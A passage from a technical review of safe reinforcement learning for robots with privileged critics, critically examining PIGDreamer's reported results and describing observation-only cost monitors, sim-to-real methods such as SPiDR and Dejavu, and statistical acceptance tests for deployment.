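*MUJICA* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses privileged critics without a world model. A robot with four wheeled legs learns to drive, climb platforms and get up after a fall using only its internal sensors. The actor receives the current sensor readings and a learned summary of recent ones, which includes estimates of the robot's speed, collisions and wheel-to-ground distances. In simulation, the reward critic and the constraint critic receive the exact values. One cost counts the motors whose torque exceeds what they can deliver at their current speed, and another counts leg collisions.

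The penalty comes from an algorithm called P3O. Leaving out the clipping that prevents overly large updates, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_R + \kappa \sum_i \max\{0, \mathcal{L}_{C_i}\}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{C_i} = \mathbb{E}\big[\rho\, A_{C_i}\big] + (1-\gamma)\big(J_{C_i} - \delta_i\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_R$ is the reward loss, $\rho$ the new probability of an action divided by its old one, $\delta_i$ the limit for cost $i$, and $\kappa$ a penalty factor. The expression $\mathcal{L}_{C_i}$ estimates how far the updated policy will exceed the limit, scaled by $1-\gamma$. While it is negative, the cost has no effect on training.

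The factor $\kappa$ must exceed a threshold, which is again 12 in the two-door problem. With $\kappa = 10$, always taking a door is still the best choice despite the penalty, while with $\kappa = 20$ the best policy meets the limit exactly. A multiplier adjusts toward the threshold automatically but may overshoot it. A fixed $\kappa$ doesn't grow with past violations, but if it is far too large, noise in the cost advantages dominates the updates whenever the policy is near its limit.

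Li and colleagues take costs directly from the simulator, which avoids the errors of a learned cost predictor but loses the data efficiency of a world model. Their critics also lack the actor's memory, so they can miss differences in risk between robots in the same physical state, as in the braking example. This probably matters less for walking, where current speeds and contacts determine most of what happens next.

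### Signs of failure

| Sign | Likely causes | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined cost falls but real cost doesn't | The actor exploits model errors, or the cost predictor misses a kind of collision | Feed recorded actions through the world model and compare predicted with measured costs |
| The multiplier stays at its upper bound | The limit is on the wrong scale or out of reach, or an accumulated term can't fall | Train briefly on cost alone and see how low the real cost gets |
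| The policy freezes | False costs in safe places, or a multiplier that grew too fast early on | Read the predicted cost while the robot stands still |
| Cost swings around the limit | Multiplier steps are too large, or real costs arrive too late | Plot both curves and see whether the multiplier peaks after the cost |

In the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, the robot starts in a safe place, so a policy that never moves incurs no cost and can look successful on a cost curve. It also produces no new collisions for the cost predictor to learn from, so the predictor's errors may persist and keep the robot where it is. Temporarily lowering the multiplier can get the robot moving again in simulation. On a real robot, it is safer to correct the predictor first with recorded collisions.

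## What the safety experiments show

PIGDreamer combines most of the parts described so far, and its experiments are the most direct published evidence on whether privileged training makes a constrained agent safer. Reward rose substantially on some tasks but safety improved little, and the privileged critics seem to have contributed only a small part of the improvement.

### The tests

Huang and colleagues gave the agent a 64 by 64 pixel colour image from an onboard camera. In five tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, a simulated point robot, car or racing car must reach goals, push a box or press buttons while avoiding hazards. In three tasks from the Guard benchmark, a four-legged ant or a humanoid must walk to a goal. The cost limit was 2 per episode. After four million environment steps, the researchers ran ten evaluation episodes of 1,000 steps each and averaged the undiscounted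 totals. They trained each method three times on each Safety-Gymnasium task.

The paper itemises the privileged signals only for the quadrotor mentioned earlier, a task that appears in none of the result tables.

If two agents both meet the cost limit, the penalty no longer pushes their costs down, so similar costs don't indicate a failure, and the better agent should earn more reward. If the weaker agent exceeds the limit, a better method should reduce the cost.

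### More reward on Guard, but not less harm

Each cell gives reward / cost:

| Method | Ant, 8 hazards | Ant, 8 "ghosts" | Humanoid, 8 hazards | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDreamer | 2.54 / 1.00 | 10.67 / 0.93 | 0.34 / 10.80 | 4.52 / 4.24 |
| Distillation | 1.32 / 10.52 | 0.50 / 1.02 | 1.41 / 24.07 | 1.08 / 11.87 |
| Informed Dreamer | 1.32 / 0.03 | 10.09 / 2.54 | −1.60 / 10.72 | 3.27 / 4.43 |
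| Scaffolder | 1.86 / 0.04 | 6.15 / 0.83 | 2.13 / 13.14 | 3.38 / 4.67 |
| PIGDreamer | 14.18 / 0.92 | 15.76 / 2.28 | 2.09 / 10.56 | 10.68 / 4.59 |

Huang and colleagues report in their introduction that PIGDreamer's average reward is 136% higher than SafeDreamer's. Its average cost is also slightly higher. Nearly two thirds of the reward gain comes from the first ant task, where PIGDreamer improved on SafeDreamer as a better constrained method should, earning more than five times the reward at about the same cost.

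On the humanoid task, where safety most needed to improve, the cost fell only from 10.80 to 10.56, still more than five times the limit. The agents probably never learned to control the humanoid's body well enough to avoid collisions. Informed Dreamer had a similar cost and a negative reward there, which suggests that the collisions didn't come from taking risks to reach the goal.

Average reward doesn't show whether a method met the cost limit. *CRAX* (2026), a newer safe reinforcement learning benchmark, gives the win to the method with the highest reward among those that meet the limit. By this rule, PIGDreamer wins the first ant task, SafeDreamer wins the second, and no method wins the humanoid task. SafeDreamer and Scaffolder each meet the limit on two tasks, and PIGDreamer meets it on one. But PIGDreamer's cost of 2.28 on the second task exceeds the limit by so little that chance could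 explain the difference, and the table doesn't give the spread between runs.

### Why the other privileged methods fell behind

The other three methods also used privileged information, and all three had a lower average reward on Guard than SafeDreamer, which used none. But Huang and colleagues report that Scaffolder and Informed Dreamer did better than SafeDreamer on Safety-Gymnasium. They attribute the lower rewards on Guard to an information gap. The privileged signals contain information that the agent's observations lack, and the agent learns a poor policy because it can't make up for what is missing.

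This explanation fits the distillation results. On Safety-Gymnasium, distillation exceeded the limit on all five tasks, with an average cost of 6.9, as one would expect when a student copies a teacher's path past hazards that only the teacher can see. However, distillation may be able to do better. Song et al. (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, found that the choice between distilling a privileged policy and learning without one depends on how random the hidden dynamics are, and that the best privileged policy isn't always the best one to distil.

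The explanation is less convincing for Scaffolder, whose deployable actor never imitates the privileged one. Its deficit on Guard comes almost entirely from the ghost task. On the humanoid task, it earned the highest reward of all five methods, but its cost was also high. In the first ant task, Scaffolder and Informed Dreamer had almost no cost and little reward. An agent misled by missing information about hazards should collide more often, so these two may have moved too little.

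Neither Scaffolder nor Informed Dreamer originally had a cost limit. Huang and colleagues added the Lagrangian part and list a single set of training settings for PIGDreamer, SafeDreamer, Informed Dreamer and Scaffolder. Shared settings are fair in one sense, but they may suit some of these methods better than others. The Guard results are therefore weak evidence that Scaffolder or Informed Dreamer is generally unsuitable for safety tasks.

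### Three tables that disagree

The PIGDreamer paper reports its Safety-Gymnasium results in three tables, each with a different comparison. These are PIGDreamer's own values, again as reward / cost:

| Task | Compared with model-free methods | Compared with distillation | Compared with nested imagination |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 14.5 / 4.2 | 17.37 / 0.93 | 17.32 / 0.43 |
| RacecarGoal1 | 18.2 / 6.8 | 10.99 / 1.17 | 11.38 / 0.83 |
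| PointPush1 | 15.6 / 0.4 | 17.10 / 1.15 | – |
| PointButton1 | 9.6 / 12.5 | 5.97 / 2.01 | – |
| PointGoal2 | – | 11.61 / 1.31 | 13.59 / 0.73 |

In the first column of results, PIGDreamer exceeds the limit on three of four tasks, with an average cost of 6.0. In the second column, the average cost on the same tasks is 1.3, and only PointButton1 exceeds the limit, by 0.01.

Variation between runs is unlikely to explain the three large differences, which are 2.7 to 4.7 times the spread given in the first table (1.2 for the two driving tasks and 2.3 for PointButton1). On RacecarGoal1 and PointButton1, reward and cost are both higher in the first table, as if those agents had trained under a looser limit. But on CarGoal1, reward is lower and cost is higher, which a looser limit wouldn't explain.

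Huang and colleagues state that they recorded all results after four million steps, and they confirm the limit of 2 for the table with the high costs. They don't mention that their tables disagree. Their claim that PIGDreamer meets its constraints and comes close to zero cost agrees with two of the tables and contradicts the third. Their code is public, so an outsider could start to resolve this by rerunning a single task, preferably RacecarGoal1, where both reward and cost differ greatly between the tables.

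Another problem with the comparison to model-free methods is that Huang and colleagues took those methods' results from a separate benchmark project, which used a cost limit of 25.

| Method | Cost limit | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 25 | 11.3 | 28.3 |
| FOCOPS | 25 | 8.9 | 38.8 |
| PPO-Lag | 25 | 5.2 | 26.6 |
| TRPO-Lag | 25 | 9.9 | 24.9 |
| PIGDreamer | 2 | 14.5 | 6.0 |

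The other methods had a cost limit of 25 and no incentive to go far below it, so PIGDreamer's lower cost is not evidence of a safer algorithm. PIGDreamer did worse relative to its own limit. Its cost of 6 was three times that limit, while the other methods ranged from just under their limit to 55% above it. The reward comparison is more favourable to PIGDreamer, since its policy would also satisfy a limit of 25. Even so, CPO, FOCOPS and TRPO-Lag all earned rewards above 21 on CarGoal1, compared with PIGDreamer's 14.5.

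The inputs probably differed too, because in the SafeDreamer paper, Huang and colleagues list CPO, PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag as methods for low-dimensional sensor readings, not images. They also report nearly zero cost for SafeDreamer on Safety-Gymnasium. If that holds, the unprivileged baseline leaves little room to improve safety on these tasks, whatever input the critic receives.

### Where the gain came from

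Huang and colleagues compared the full PIGDreamer system with two reduced versions on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks to find out which part helped. The first used no privileged information, and the second kept the privileged critics but dropped the alignment loss. The second was only marginally better than the first, while the full system was much better.

According to the paper, a privileged critic improves the value estimates, but this isn't enough for a substantial gain; alignment helps more because the actor learns to infer the privileged information from its images.

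| | Without alignment | With alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric critic | Baseline | Not tested |
| Privileged critic | Marginal gain | Large gain |

Alignment with a symmetric critic is untested, so it isn't clear whether the full system needs its privileged critics. If this combination did as well as the full system, engineers could leave out the privileged critics and, with them, the main reason for a second world model. If it did clearly worse, the privileged critics would be useful, but only together with alignment. That is plausible because a critic may correctly assign a high cost to driving toward a distant hazard, but the actor can't respond if its latent state is the same with and without the hazard. Alignment could make the latent state reflect the hazard, so that the actor can act on what the critic has learned.

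Until someone tests this combination, PIGDreamer's results don't support the claim that a privileged cost critic makes an agent safer. Even the marginal gain may not come from the critics alone, because the version without alignment apparently also kept the privileged reward and cost predictors. Theorem 3.3 doesn't settle whether a privileged cost critic improves safety, because it isn't about learned critics. Lambrechts and colleagues note that alignment and similar ways of improving the latent state still lack a detailed theoretical justification.

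The ablation is also too limited to show that privileged critics don't work. It has three runs per task, and most hazards in its tasks are visible to the camera. A critic with access to the true state has its clearest advantage when the risk depends on something hidden or on what the agent has noticed. The critics' signal could also have been weakened if the two world models predicted different hazards. Hu and colleagues removed Scaffolder's components one at a time and found that all of them mattered, though how much each contributed depended on the task. They also found that privileged training made estimates of the policy's return more accurate. Their experiments had no cost limit, so nobody has yet shown the same for estimates of harm.

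### The ceiling test

PIGDreamer did no better than SafeDreamer on PointButton1, where a robot has to press buttons among moving objects. To find out why, Huang and colleagues gave an agent the privileged information directly, but it did no better either. They conclude that this information adds nothing useful in this task.

They ran this check after the main experiment, but it's more useful beforehand. It involves training two agents with the same algorithm, cost limit and number of steps, one whose actor sees the privileged signals and one whose actor sees only the deployable observations. The first agent can't be deployed, but its performance gives a rough ceiling on how much the signals can help. Hu and colleagues similarly compared Scaffolder with policies that kept their privileged sensors.

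If the two agents perform equally well, a complicated system for using the same signals in training is unlikely to improve final performance. It might still speed up learning, so the engineer should compare the learning curves as well as the final results.

A large gap is necessary but not sufficient. In the two-door problem the gap is large, but no training method can reduce it. The engineer therefore also needs to know how much of the signal the agent's history reveals. The prediction test from the section on choosing signals can estimate this.

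An equal result may also mean that the privileged agent trained for too short a time, that the task is too hard for the algorithm even with full information, or that the agent received the wrong signals. When objects move, their speeds affect future collisions, but the published list of signals for the quadrotor includes the positions of hazards and not their speeds. If the PointButton1 agent received a similar list, the result doesn't show whether signals that include the objects' motion would help. The easiest next step would be to repeat the ceiling test with those speeds added.

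The same test would help explain the Guard humanoid's cost of about 10. If an agent that sees every hazard still has that cost, the problem is control of the body, which no critic input will fix. If its cost falls below 2, the problem is missing information.

### What later studies add

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of PIGDreamer. The closest later comparison, the Reinformed Dreamer study by Lambrechts and colleagues, does not include PIGDreamer or a cost limit.

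Other safe-learning experiments from 2026 show how much a small evaluation can mislead. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) tests whether signals from a vision-language model help a driving agent stay under a cost limit of 25. With three seeds, two training lengths and 20 evaluation episodes per run, the average cost was 17.3 with the signals and 24.2 without them. The paper describes the improvement as small and consistent across seeds and training lengths. But the share of catastrophic episodes, those with a cost above 100, fell from 8% to 5%, a difference of only three episodes out of 120.

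*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports results for what appears to be the same method on the same task, with the same seeds but 200 episodes per run. The average costs were 34.7 and 36.1, the catastrophe rates were 12.7% and 13.2%, and the paper reports no detectable improvement. Huang and colleagues evaluated PIGDreamer with only ten episodes, half as many as the earlier study whose result disappeared in the 200-episode evaluation.

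Ten episodes are too few to estimate a policy's average cost reliably because harm tends to come in clusters. Suppose a policy drives through a hazard in one episode out of ten and incurs a cost of 20 each time. Its true average cost is 2 per episode. About 35% of ten-episode evaluations would include no such episode and give an average of 0, while 26% would include at least two and give an average of 4 or more. With 200 episodes, the typical error falls to about 0.4.

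More episodes can't remove the differences between training runs, and these can be much larger for safety than for reward. *RECREG* (2026) tests Dreamer with an augmented Lagrangian, the same kind of penalty that PIGDreamer uses, but without privileged information. On PointGoal1, with five seeds, the penalty lowered the rate of safety violations from 0.056 to 0.011. The reported spread was 3% of the mean for the return and 78% for the violation rate. Two shielding methods, which override actions that look unsafe, had fewer violations and lower returns. The paper suggests that a fluctuating penalty makes it harder for the Lagrangian version to reduce violations.

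### A fair comparison

A new study needs at least six versions of the same agent: a symmetric, a state-only and a memory-state critic, each with and without alignment. All six should have the same cost limit, converted to the critic's scale in the same way.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Memory-state against symmetric, both without alignment | What the true state contributes through the critic alone |
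| Memory-state against state-only | Whether the critic needs to know what the agent has noticed |
| Symmetric with alignment against symmetric without | What a better latent state contributes alone |
| The gain from the memory-state critic with alignment, against its gain without | Whether the critic helps more once the actor can recognise hazards |

In a system like PIGDreamer, the symmetric critic receives the ordinary latent state $x^-$, and the memory-state critic receives both $x^-$ and the privileged latent state $x^+$. The state-only critic should receive the physical quantities decoded from $x^+$, such as positions and speeds, rather than $x^+$ itself, because $x^+$ comes from a recurrent model and may contain some of the agent's past actions.

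Everything else should stay the same, including the imagination procedure and the inputs of the reward and cost predictors. If the predictors were privileged only in the versions with a privileged critic, the comparison would again mix the effects of the critic and the predictors. The comparison should also include an agent without any privileged information and the fully informed agent from the ceiling test.

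The tasks should include at least one in which hazards disappear from view or the agent can skip a check. Otherwise the state-only and memory-state critics may perform about equally, as they did in the drone chase, and the study will provide little evidence about the cases where they should differ.

*CRAX* sets a good statistical example, with ten seeds, 95% confidence intervals and one cost limit for all methods. It also reports how much harm each method causes during training, which matters if any of the training happens on a real robot. *SGPC* (2026) compares all its methods at cost limits of 25, 15 and 5, using five seeds. Using several limits shows whether a method is better in general or only at one limit.

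Average cost should not be the only measure of safety. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, the baseline stayed within the cost limit of 25 in 79% of its episodes, yet its average cost was 36.1 because a minority of episodes had very high costs. Reporting the share of episodes above the limit, and above four times the limit, shows this pattern. Testing all methods on the same layouts reduces noise, but researchers must check that the simulator reproduces those layouts. In this experiment, Bullet Safety-Gym didn't reproduce the starting positions from the seeds.

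Training six versions on three tasks with five seeds each takes 90 runs. At PIGDreamer's average of about 34 hours per run, that is roughly 3,000 hours on a single graphics processor. The ceiling test can reduce this total by ruling out unsuitable tasks early. If the total is still too high, it seems better to drop a task than to use fewer seeds, since with two or three seeds even a large difference in safety cost may be noise.

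## Deploying the policy without the privileged information

The deployed robot keeps the encoder, the sequence model and the actor. It also keeps the constants that rescale sensor readings, the rule that clears the memory between episodes, and the conversion of the actor's output into motor commands. These last three are easy to overlook, and privileged information can enter several of them even after engineers have deleted the critics, the privileged world model and everything else used only in training.

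### Checking for leaks

If privileged information leaks into the actor's input, the policy looks better in simulation than it will be on the robot. Normalisation can cause such a leak. Programs usually subtract a mean from each sensor reading and divide by a standard deviation, which is harmless if these constants are frozen. But if a program normalises the observations and the privileged values together as one vector, a large privileged value shrinks every sensor reading, and the actor can learn to infer that value from the shrunken readings.

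Resets can also leak privileged information. Suppose the simulator for the two-door problem alternates the hazard between left and right, and the actor's memory carries over from one episode to the next. An actor that tracks whether the episode is odd or even then always finds the safe door, although it never receives a privileged input.

Chen and colleagues train the actor's encoder to match the critic's. This doesn't leak privileged information to the policy, because the actor's encoder still computes its output from sensor readings alone. A single encoder shared by the actor and critic does leak it if the encoder takes privileged values as extra inputs, even if engineers plan to replace those inputs with zeros at deployment.

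The earlier test, which replaces the privileged state with random numbers, catches only direct inputs. Three more checks cover the rest:

1. Export the policy to a standalone file that accepts only sensor readings and past actions. Replay recorded episodes through it on a computer without the simulator. The action probabilities must match those logged in training.
2. Run the simulator twice with the same observations but different hidden facts, such as the hazard on the left and then on the right. The action probabilities must be identical until the observations differ.
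3. Let the program reset as usual, and train a small classifier to predict the hidden fact from the memory before any informative observation arrives. In the two-door problem, it should be right half the time. More than about 53% correct over 1,000 new episodes suggests a leak.

The two-door problem also has a known maximum return without privileged information, so a policy that earns clearly more than 5.2 within the cost limit must be getting information it shouldn't have.

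### A monitor that needs only observations

The cost critic would be useful on the robot as an alarm that triggers a stop when the predicted cost gets too high, but a privileged critic can't do this because it needs the true state. Giving it the most likely state instead is dangerous because the critic then ignores less likely states that are costly. In the tail-risk example, where a state that costs 10 has a 5% chance, the most likely state is harmless, so the critic predicts 0.

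The monitor therefore needs its own cost estimate, computed from observations. The following recipe is a proposal, not a tested method:

1. Freeze the actor and the cost critic, and run the actor in the simulator.
2. At each step, record the observation, the action and the critic's output $V_C(s_t, m_t)$.
3. Train a recurrent network $M$ to predict that output from the observations and actions so far, using squared error.
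4. Compare its predictions with measured costs in new episodes.

Squared error is the right choice for training the monitor because it is minimized by the average of the critic's outputs over the belief, which equals the expected cost given the history, $M(h) = V_C(h)$. In the example, this average is 0.5. Absolute error would give the median, which is 0, and SafeDreamer's logarithmic scale would again give too low a value. A monitor that output the cost of the worst possible state would give 10 wherever it couldn't rule out the hazard, so the robot would stop almost everywhere. If rare disasters matter more than the average, the monitor should learn the pooled cost distribution instead, as described for tail risk.

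The monitor should keep its own record of the history, because the actor's memory may have dropped facts that matter for risk. The monitor's training episodes must come from the deployable actor. If they came from an actor that sees the hazards, that actor's turns would reveal where the hazards were, and the monitor would learn to rely on clues that the deployed robot never produces.

Other systems contain similar parts. Li and colleagues' robot predicts collisions from its last six observations, but it passes the predictions to the actor instead of using them as an alarm. Chen and colleagues retrain their touch encoder on data collected while that encoder controls the hand. A monitor also needs retraining on data collected while it is running if its alarms change what the robot does, because the robot then reaches situations missing from the first round of data.

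Such a monitor can't detect hidden hazards. In the forklift example, it outputs 0.005 at the end of the shelf whether or not a forklift is hidden there, so any threshold stops the robot at every such shelf or at none. The monitor can react to a skipped check or a blocked camera if training included such cases. But it learns from the critic, so it also learns the critic's mistakes about the real world.

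### Missing information and a wrong simulator

A deployed policy can fall short for two reasons. First, it lacks information that the trainer had, and would lack it even in a perfect simulator. This is why 4.8 points of reward are lost in the two-door problem. Second, the simulator may not match the real world. A privileged critic doesn't help with this, because the "true state" it receives is only the simulator's state. If hidden forklifts hit the robot in 5% of real encounters but only 2% of simulated ones, the actor will learn from the 2% rate even if the critic is perfect.

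Engineers can measure the effect of missing information with the ceiling test, which is run in simulation. They can measure the effect of the simulator's errors separately by comparing the deployable agent's results in simulation and in reality, provided that both tests use the same starting conditions.

*Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (Yu, Huey and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the second effect can be in robot experiments. Its method, SCORE, starts with a policy that imitates human demonstrations on a real robot arm with a multi-fingered hand. This base policy turns random noise into an action. SCORE freezes it and trains a second, smaller policy in simulation to choose the noise and add a small correction to the action. The robot therefore stays close to actions that the demonstrations support. The actor receives a depth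 camera's point cloud and joint readings, while the critic receives the simulator's state.

The researchers also trained a symmetric version, whose critic received the same inputs as the actor. In tests across 4,096 simulated environments, the policy trained with the privileged critic learned in fewer steps and succeeded more often across tasks. They didn't report testing the symmetric version on the robot, so its real-world success is unknown.

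Two of the methods they compared with SCORE also used privileged critics. The averages over eight tasks, such as grasping a bottle or picking up a credit card, were:

| Method | Privileged critic | Limit on actions | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | – | – | 1.8% | 37.8% |
| FPO | Yes | None | 61.8% | 17.8% |
| Residual RL | Yes | Small corrections to the base policy | 68.3% | 59.5% |
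| SCORE | Yes | Choice of noise plus small corrections | 76.2% | 89.9% |

FPO improved greatly in simulation but performed worse than the base policy on the real robot. In one task, it learned to hit the table and trap a ball by exploiting the simulator's contact physics. Its critic had access to the simulator's state throughout. The restriction on actions most likely explains the difference between SCORE and FPO on the real robot.

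The real tests were often easier than the simulated ones, with fewer random positions, so the two success columns aren't directly comparable. Each task also had only 8 to 24 real trials. SCORE screwed in a light bulb in all eight attempts, but that result is still compatible with a true failure rate of 31%.

These success rates don't guarantee that the policy satisfies a constraint. Yu and colleagues set no cost limit, and a robot can complete its task and still hit something on the way.

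### Penalising disagreement between simulators

Domain randomisation, a common response to simulator errors, trains the policy in many simulators with different friction, masses or motor strengths. It keeps the average cost across these simulators within the limit, but the real cost may be higher. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one of two actions leads to a permanently costly situation with probability 0.6 in every simulator but 0.7 in reality. With a discount of 0.9, the action's expected cost is 5.4 in simulation, exactly at the limit, and 6.3 in reality. A policy trained with domain randomisation takes this action because it meets the limit in simulation and earns more reward than the other.

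Their method, SPiDR, adds a penalty to the cost. It rests on the bound

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \le \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[C_{\xi}(\pi)\big] + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_\xi(s,a)\big],$$

where $\xi$ is a simulator's settings, $D_\xi$ is the distance between its predicted next states and the real ones, and $L$ is how sharply future cost can change with the state. The second expectation runs over the situations that the policy visits in the simulators. Nobody knows $D_\xi$ without real data, so SPiDR replaces it with the disagreement among $n$ simulators:

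$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \omega\, v(s,a), \qquad v(s,a) = \sum_j \operatorname{Var}\big(s'_{1,j}, \dots, s'_{n,j}\big).$$

Here $s'_{i,j}$ is coordinate $j$ of the next state in simulator $i$. If the simulators' predictions of one coordinate have a standard deviation of 0.1, a weight $\omega$ of 45 adds 0.45 to the cost of that step. The policy learns to avoid actions whose outcome depends strongly on settings that are not known exactly. The rest of training stays the same, including the critics, which learn from $\tilde c$.

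As and colleagues prove that a policy that meets the limit with a large enough penalty also meets it in reality. They assume that future cost changes smoothly with the state. To justify using disagreement as the penalty, they also assume that reality is close to the average of the simulators and that the simulators always disagree at least a little. The last assumption matters most in practice. If reality has a patch of ice that none of the simulators contains, they may all predict the same harmless outcome there, in which case the variance is zero and no value of $\omega$ helps.

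The tests were still encouraging. SPiDR met its limits in all six simulated transfer tasks, while ordinary domain randomisation failed in all six. One task trained a race car in simulators without tyre forces and tested it in one that had them, so the method can sometimes handle effects missing from every training simulator. On real hardware, SPiDR met the limit with a small race car in five trials and a four-legged robot in ten. Domain randomisation exceeded both limits, although it had met them in simulation. Setting the race car's simulated cost limit to zero didn't keep the real car within its limit either.

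The safety of the first real run depends on guessing a large enough weight $\omega$. As et al. recommend starting with a high weight and lowering it until the cost measured on the real system approaches the limit. The final weight therefore depends on real data, even though the policy trains only in simulation.

The theory covers policies that see the full state. According to As and colleagues, it extends directly to policies that use the history, but they don't work out the proof. One could treat the true state and the actor's memory together as a larger state. The memory depends on sensor readings, however, so the distance in the bound would have to include errors in the simulated sensors, whereas $v$ measures only physical disagreement.

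One experiment tested a policy that acts on images, in a task where a cart swings up a pole. The policy received three greyscale frames, while the penalty used the simulator's true state. The policy met the safety limit, and training took 33 minutes instead of 30. Three frames reveal most of the motion, so this result provides little evidence about hidden hazards.

### Testing a new policy on the old policy's data

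*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) presents Dejavu, a method that assumes a safe policy is already running in the real environment. Dejavu uses recordings from that policy to decide whether a candidate trained in simulation may replace it.

The method reweights each recorded cost by how much more or less likely the candidate was to take the same actions:

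$$X = \sum_{t<H} \gamma^t \min(\rho_t, \rho_{\max})\, c_t, \qquad \rho_t = \prod_{i \le t} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i \mid s_i)}.$$

In the two-door problem, suppose the old policy takes each door 5% of the time and the detour otherwise, for an expected cost of 0.05. The candidate takes each door 8% of the time. We can estimate its cost without running it by counting each collision recorded under the old policy 8/5 = 1.6 times. The average then becomes 0.08, the candidate's true cost.

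An average from limited data can fall below the true mean, so Dejavu computes an upper confidence bound by simulated betting. For each possible value $m$ of the mean, it starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the true mean is lower. If $m$ is the true mean, the capital doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. Dejavu rules out every value for which the capital reaches $1/\alpha$. It accepts the candidate once all remaining values, plus an allowance for costs after the recording ends, are below the limit. Engineers can check the bound after every batch of episodes without weakening the guarantee.

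Repeated tests would eventually let an unsafe policy through, so Dejavu divides a fixed total error probability among the tests in shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. It holds back part of each share in case a candidate fails. If a test succeeds, its error allowance carries over to the next test. In the experiments, the probability of ever deploying an unsafe policy was at most 10%, including 2.5% for a mistake about the initial policy.

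This guarantee doesn't depend on the simulator's quality. A poor simulator only produces candidates that need more data or never pass. But several other assumptions must hold:

- The initial policy is safe, and costs have a known maximum.
- Episodes are independent, and the real environment doesn't change.
- The weights $\rho_t$ never exceed the cap $\rho_{\max}$. If they do, the method underestimates the cost. The average capped weight should be 1, and a lower value reveals the problem.
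- Engineers haven't used the current policy's real data to train or choose the candidate. A world model trained on those recordings breaks this rule, so it would need separate episodes.

The amount of data needed can be large. For the candidate above, with a cost limit of 0.1 and an error probability of 5%, the lower bound of Tangri and Calliess gives about 1,770 episodes on average, even though this problem has only one decision. In longer episodes the weights multiply, so if a candidate is 10% more likely to take each of 100 recorded actions, the episode has a weight of about 13,800. Candidates must therefore stay close to the policy they replace.

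Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks with 20 seeds each. In every task, they used one simulator as the real environment and trained in another that was deliberately too optimistic. Dejavu's guarantee held, and it earned more reward than the other safe methods, including SPiDR. An older, similar test was also safe but hardly ever accepted a new policy. None of the experiments used a physical robot.

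The proofs again assume that policies see the full state. Extending them to policies that see only observations looks easier here, because computing the weights requires only the two policies' action probabilities, which can depend on recorded observations, as the two-door example shows. The candidate policy must rebuild its memory from the old policy's recordings, and the real system must be able to measure the costs.

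| | SPiDR | Dejavu |
|---|---|---|
| Used | During training | Before each deployment |
| Real data | None for the first run, some to adjust the penalty | Many episodes from a safe policy |
| Guarantee | Average cost within the limit if the penalty covers the mismatch | Small probability of ever deploying a policy above the limit |
| Theory covers hidden information | No | No |
| Evidence | Two real robots and simulated tasks | Simulated tasks only |

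The two methods can work together, with SPiDR producing candidates and Dejavu deciding which to accept.

### An acceptance test

A first deployment has no data from an earlier safe policy, so engineers have to test the policy itself. If $n$ independent episodes contain no violation, the violation rate is below $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$ with 95% confidence.

| Clean episodes | Violation rate could still be |
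|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Ten episodes, the number used to evaluate PIGDreamer, are enough to find a policy that fails all the time but not one that fails in every fifth episode. For a limit of 1%, a reasonable procedure is:

1. Write down what counts as a violation, and choose something the real robot can measure. As and colleagues chose joint limits for their four-legged robot partly because its joint sensors are reliable.
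2. Freeze the exported policy together with its monitor, and run the leak checks.
3. Run at least 300 simulated episodes under normal conditions, with a new layout each time.
4. Run the stress tests below in simulation.
5. Run 300 real episodes, starting at low speed with soft obstacles. Count every human intervention as a violation.
6. Accept the policy only if all 300 are clean. A plan that tolerates one violation needs 473 episodes from the start, and one that tolerates two needs 628.

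Even a good policy can fail a test that requires zero violations in 300 episodes. If its true violation rate is 0.1% per episode, it has a 26% chance of at least one violation.

A few episodes with very high costs can dominate the average, so engineers should also check the average cost. They should stop the robot after a violation to limit the damage from any one episode.

Normal episodes rarely contain the situations that matter most, so the stress tests create them. The first kind of test hides hazards behind corners and shelves, or lets them pass out of view before the robot reaches them. Comparing these runs with hazard-free ones shows whether the robot slows down where it can't see. The second kind degrades the sensors with noise, delays, frozen images and missing frames. Each condition needs its own failure count, because pooling the results can hide a serious weakness in one condition.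 With ten conditions, showing that every failure rate is below 1%, with 95% confidence in all the results together, requires 528 episodes without a failure in each condition.

The third kind of test forces rare states to occur. A forklift stands behind the shelf in 10% of visits, so 300 encounters would normally take 3,000 visits, but they take only 300 if the simulator places it there every time. If none of these encounters ends in a collision, we can be about 95% confident that the collision rate is at most 1% per encounter, or 0.1% per visit if the 10% is right. The robot should still drive up to the shelf normally, because starting it in front of the forklift with an empty memory tests a situation the policy would never face.

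Any change to the policy requires a new test, and repeated attempts make a pass weaker evidence of safety. A policy with a true violation rate of 1% has a 5% chance of completing 300 episodes without a violation. If engineers test up to ten such policies and deploy the first that passes, they have about a 40% chance of deploying one of them. They should fix the number of attempts in advance and divide the 5% among them. With ten attempts, each policy must again complete 528 episodes without a violation.
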